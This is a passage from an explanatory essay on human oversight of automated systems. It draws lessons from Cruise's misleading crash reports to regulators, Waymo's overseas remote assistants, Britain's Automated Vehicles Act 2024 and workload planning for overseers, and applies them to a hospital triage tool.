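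At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues in Cruise's emergency chat channel that the car's data showed it had moved again. Staff discussed the dragging at a 6 a.m. meeting about the crash, which more than 100 people attended. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. The company kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even after senior staff knew otherwise.

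### What the regulators heard

Later that morning, Cruise briefed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. While preparing, a company lawyer had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". Staff decided to show the full video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions. The internet connection was poor, the officials did not see the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. Cruise also played the video for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) without mentioning the dragging, although the department maintains that the video it saw ended at the first stop.

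Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon. But it also had to file a written report covering events before, during and after the crash, and that report left out the dragging.

Cruise had assigned a paralegal to prepare its reports to NHTSA. For the follow-up report due after ten days, he asked colleagues for any news about the incident, particularly about the pedestrian. One replied, "Unfortunately no," meaning only that he had no news of her medical condition. The paralegal thought he meant there was no news at all, and wrote in the report that there were no updates. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that a lawyer checked the report before the paralegal filed it.

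Cruise was not necessarily wrong to give this task to a paralegal. A firm could also hire an outside company to write its incident reports, as European banks are allowed to do. But the writer needs to hear what the engineers know, and somebody who understands both the crash and the law has to read the report. Cruise arranged neither, although dozens of its employees could have corrected the mistake in one sentence.

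The DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, and Cruise soon stopped operating them nationwide. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 for the incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). That November, Cruise agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Prosecutors agreed not to pursue the charge if Cruise met their conditions for three years, including a safety compliance programme and annual reports.

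Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of submitting a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, which is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding. Cruise had chosen and paid its investigator, so the milder finding deserves some caution. But the report included many embarrassing details, and prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing it.

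### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, also uses people to watch its cars remotely. On 4 February 2026 its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee that some of these workers are in the Philippines. When the car's software cannot interpret a situation, it can send a worker a request for advice. The workers "provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles", Peña said, according to SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026).

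Senator Ed Markey opened an investigation into remote assistance and the next day called the use of people overseas a safety issue. Waymo replied by letter two weeks later. The company has about 70 agents on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a separate team in the United States, which handles crashes and other safety incidents, can move a stopped car. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that staff had never used that ability on American roads, and that the cars can reject an agent's suggestion.

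Senator Markey's office reported that Waymo was the only major operator with remote assistants abroad, and argued that this created risks to safety, security and privacy. One concern is delay. A car at 45 mph travels 33 feet in half a second, so even a short lag would matter if an agent had to prevent a collision. Delay matters much less if the car has stopped at a blocked junction and is waiting for advice. Waymo's description of the job therefore answers much of the concern about delay, provided that agents do nothing more urgent in practice.

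A remote agent who has never driven in San Francisco may misread a temporary sign or a police officer's gesture, even with a good connection. Training can reduce that risk, but a foreign driving licence doesn't show that the agent has had it. An intruder who got into the system could send bad advice from anywhere, so security doesn't depend only on distance. An overseas centre makes it harder for American regulators to inspect the premises or question the staff. These concerns would be the same whether Waymo employed the agents itself or hired them through a contractor.

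Waymo's assurance that its cars can reject bad advice is weaker than it sounds, because the software requests help when it cannot resolve a situation alone, which is also when it is least able to detect a wrong answer. All seven companies that Senator Markey investigated claimed that their systems would ignore dangerous advice, but his office said that an NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car cast doubt on this.

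The office also found that companies were setting their own limits on delay. Markey promised a bill with standards for delay, the agents' location and qualifications, and reporting. A narrower California law, passed in 2024, will require driverless car companies from July 2026 to give emergency services a dedicated telephone line and to fit their cars with a device that lets officials at the scene speak to a remote operator. That should help a firefighter who finds someone under a car, but the law does not regulate where the operator may work.

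### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has tried to decide in advance who is responsible for a self-driving car. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. Under the Act, a vehicle is not driving itself if a person is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Uber's test car would have failed that condition, because its safety depended on Vasquez being ready to brake. A company therefore cannot get such a car authorised by assigning someone to watch it.

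The Act divides responsibility among three roles.

| Role | Who fills it | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Usually the car's manufacturer or the developer of its driving system | Making sure the car continues to drive itself safely and legally |
| Licensed operator | The company overseeing a journey with no responsible person aboard, such as a taxi ride | Detecting and dealing with problems during the journey |
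| User-in-charge | A person in the car who could take control, on journeys that need one | Taking over after a proper warning, and matters such as insurance |

While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives. If the car runs a red light, the regulator pursues the authorised entity instead. This largely removes the crumple zone that Elish describes, although the user can still commit an offence by ignoring a request to take over.

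One company may be both the authorised entity and the licensed operator. If they are separate, the operator could hire a contractor to staff its control room, but it would remain responsible to the regulator for how the contractor handled problems. A deployer using an AI system in a hospital has no equivalent licence that could be withdrawn.

The Act also makes it a criminal offence for the authorised entity or operator to give the authorities false or misleading safety information, or to withhold information they have required. This kind of failure ruined Cruise's relations with its regulators. The offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. A manager whom the company has named for the purpose can also be liable, and British banks must similarly name a manager responsible for outsourcing. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them,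 without assigning blame.

Under an earlier law, passed in 2018, the car's insurer pays people injured when an insured car is driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. An injured pedestrian does not have to work out whether the fault lay in the software, the sensors or the control room.

Most of the 2024 Act depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no serious crash has yet tested the full system of authorised entities and licensed operators.

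### What an overseer needs

The EU's AI Act requires deployers to ensure that human overseers have competence, authority and support, but it leaves open the practical details, which the car cases help to fill in.

An overseer needs enough time to act. In Tempe, the alarm sounded a fifth of a second before impact, so an operator who waited for it would have had no time to act. Elish describes a similar weakness in the rules for aircraft autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people handle sudden handovers badly. The time available depends on the job as well as the software. A reviewer who checks a hospital's triage tool while patients are still in the waiting room may have several minutes to correct a mistake, but one who reads the records a week later is too late to correct it.

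The overseer also needs information from a source other than the system being supervised. The Cruise car's sensors did not detect the woman underneath it, so an agent who saw only the car's interpretation would have missed her too. A reviewer at the hospital who sees the tool's recommendation and short explanation, but not the nurse's notes, is in a similar position.

Authority has to include the power to stop the system without persuading somebody else. Vasquez had that power over one car. A Waymo agent who only gives advice has less, much like ValuJet's representatives at SabreTech. Somebody must also be able to stop every copy of the system. On the day after the Cruise crash, engineers and safety staff asked whether the company should ground its fleet until it had improved how well the cars detected people near or underneath them. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided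 that the data did not justify it. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars in California.

Workload determines whether an overseer can use any of these powers. After the crash in Tempe, Uber went back to two operators per car and limited each to four hours per shift in the driver's seat. It also installed cameras that alerted the operators and a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. With these changes, the company took on the job of keeping its operators attentive instead of just demanding that they be.

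Remote teams may also have to help many cars at once. Suppose 70 agents support 2,800 cars, each car asks for advice once every two hours, and each request takes a minute. The agents receive 1,400 requests an hour, which is enough work for about 23 of them. If a power cut then disables the traffic lights and every car asks for advice every ten minutes, the team receives 16,800 requests an hour, enough work for 280 agents. A contract that sets staffing by the average number of requests would provide too few agents during such an outage, when oversight matters most.

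Finally, an overseer needs a way to reach someone who can change the system. Uber's operators regularly encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and the company trained them to expect it. Yet its engineers did not build the same expectation into the software until after Herzberg's death, even though they worked for the same company as the operators. When a hospital hires an agency to review its triage tool overnight, a reviewer can move one patient up the queue, but only the vendor can change the setting that ranked the patient too low. If the reviewer's report stops at the agency, the tool will make the same mistake the next night.
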